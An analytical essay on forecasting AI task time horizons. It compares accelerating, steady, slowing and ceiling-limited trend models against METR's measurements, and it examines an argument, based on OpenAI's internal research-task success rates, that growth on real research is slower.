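Time horizons could grow at a steady exponential rate or change pace once. Their growth could also speed up gradually, or slow down gradually as they approach a limit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four such statistical models fit the past data about equally well.

The next table compares three hypothetical trends over three years of data and a two-year forecast. Over the first three years, the doubling time falls from 194 to 99 days in the accelerating trend and rises from 99 to 194 days in the slowing trend.

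| Time | Accelerating | Steady, doubling every 131 days | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.8 min | 3.5 min | 2.6 min |
| 1.5 years | 54 min | 63 min | 74 min |
| 3 years | 26 hours | 19 hours | 14 hours |
| 5 years | 9,950 hours | 910 hours | 83 hours |

During the first three years, both bent trends stay within 0.45 doublings of the steady one, which is less than the standard error of most single horizons. With eleven models spread evenly over the three years and independent errors of half a doubling, the bend would have a z-score of about 1.3, well short of significance. Two years later, the accelerating trend predicts a horizon 120 times as long as the slowing trend does.

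This supports the claim that the data can't determine the shape of the trend, but short-term forecasts are less uncertain than long-term ones. The three trends give fairly similar horizons for the next six months. They diverge later because small differences in slope accumulate, so a forecast several years ahead depends more on the assumed shape than on the existing measurements.

Ge and colleagues (2026) proposed a curve that levels off. In the standard version, the horizon grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. The slowdown is hard to see early on, because the horizon is only 0.4 doublings below the exponential trend when it reaches a quarter of the ceiling. At half the ceiling, where growth in hours is fastest, it is one doubling below.

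One doubling is about METR's usual margin of error for a single model. A levelling curve could therefore have reached its midpoint without an obvious departure from exponential growth. For the same reason, data from before the midpoint are of very little use for estimating the ceiling. Up to a horizon of 5 hours, a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours differ by less than a tenth of a doubling. Forecasting a limit from a good fit is therefore risky, and a good exponential fit doesn't show that there is no limit.

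Later models offer a partial test. If the curve had passed its midpoint when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the ceiling would be below 10 hours 40 minutes. METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both intervals extend below 10 hours 40 minutes, so neither estimate alone rules out such a low ceiling. But the two estimates, together with continued fast growth on TH2, make it rather implausible. There could still be a higher ceiling that horizons have not yet approached.

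### Slower growth on real research

Naam argues that METR's horizons are far too long for real research tasks and that this gap is widening. The widening is the more serious objection to METR's trend, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged.

His comparison of levels relies on extrapolating METR's 80% horizon, using the rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling. This gives an expected horizon of about 9 hours, which is 33 times the 16 minutes he calculates for OpenAI's internal tasks. The 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, or 15 times the 16 minutes. The models differ, so 15 isn't the correct ratio either, but more than half of the stated gap comes from extending METR's results to models it hadn't measured.

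Such extensions are common. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks that take humans 30 to 40 hours. His estimate depends on the relationship between the index and human time holding beyond the range where METR could measure it reliably on TH1.1.

Naam has better data on growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks on their own between March and October 2026. A logistic curve through the success rates for two ranges of task length gives a rough estimate of the agents' time horizons, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

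| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows by 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely grows, and at that pace would take about 19 months to double. Naam bases his claim of much slower growth on the change in the 80% horizon from June to October.

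Both results come from the same four success rates. The slope became flatter because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the 50% horizon moved much further than the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are also less certain because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to about 15 minutes. Success rates on short tasks would be much better evidence of whether reliability has stalled.

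Even the five-month figure may partly reflect changes in which tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate, as well as changes in the models. Success rates would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. To test whether the gap is also widening, OpenAI could have experts time a fixed sample of its internal tasks and run each new model on that sample. If METR ran the same models on TH2 over the same months, the two slopes would be directly comparable.
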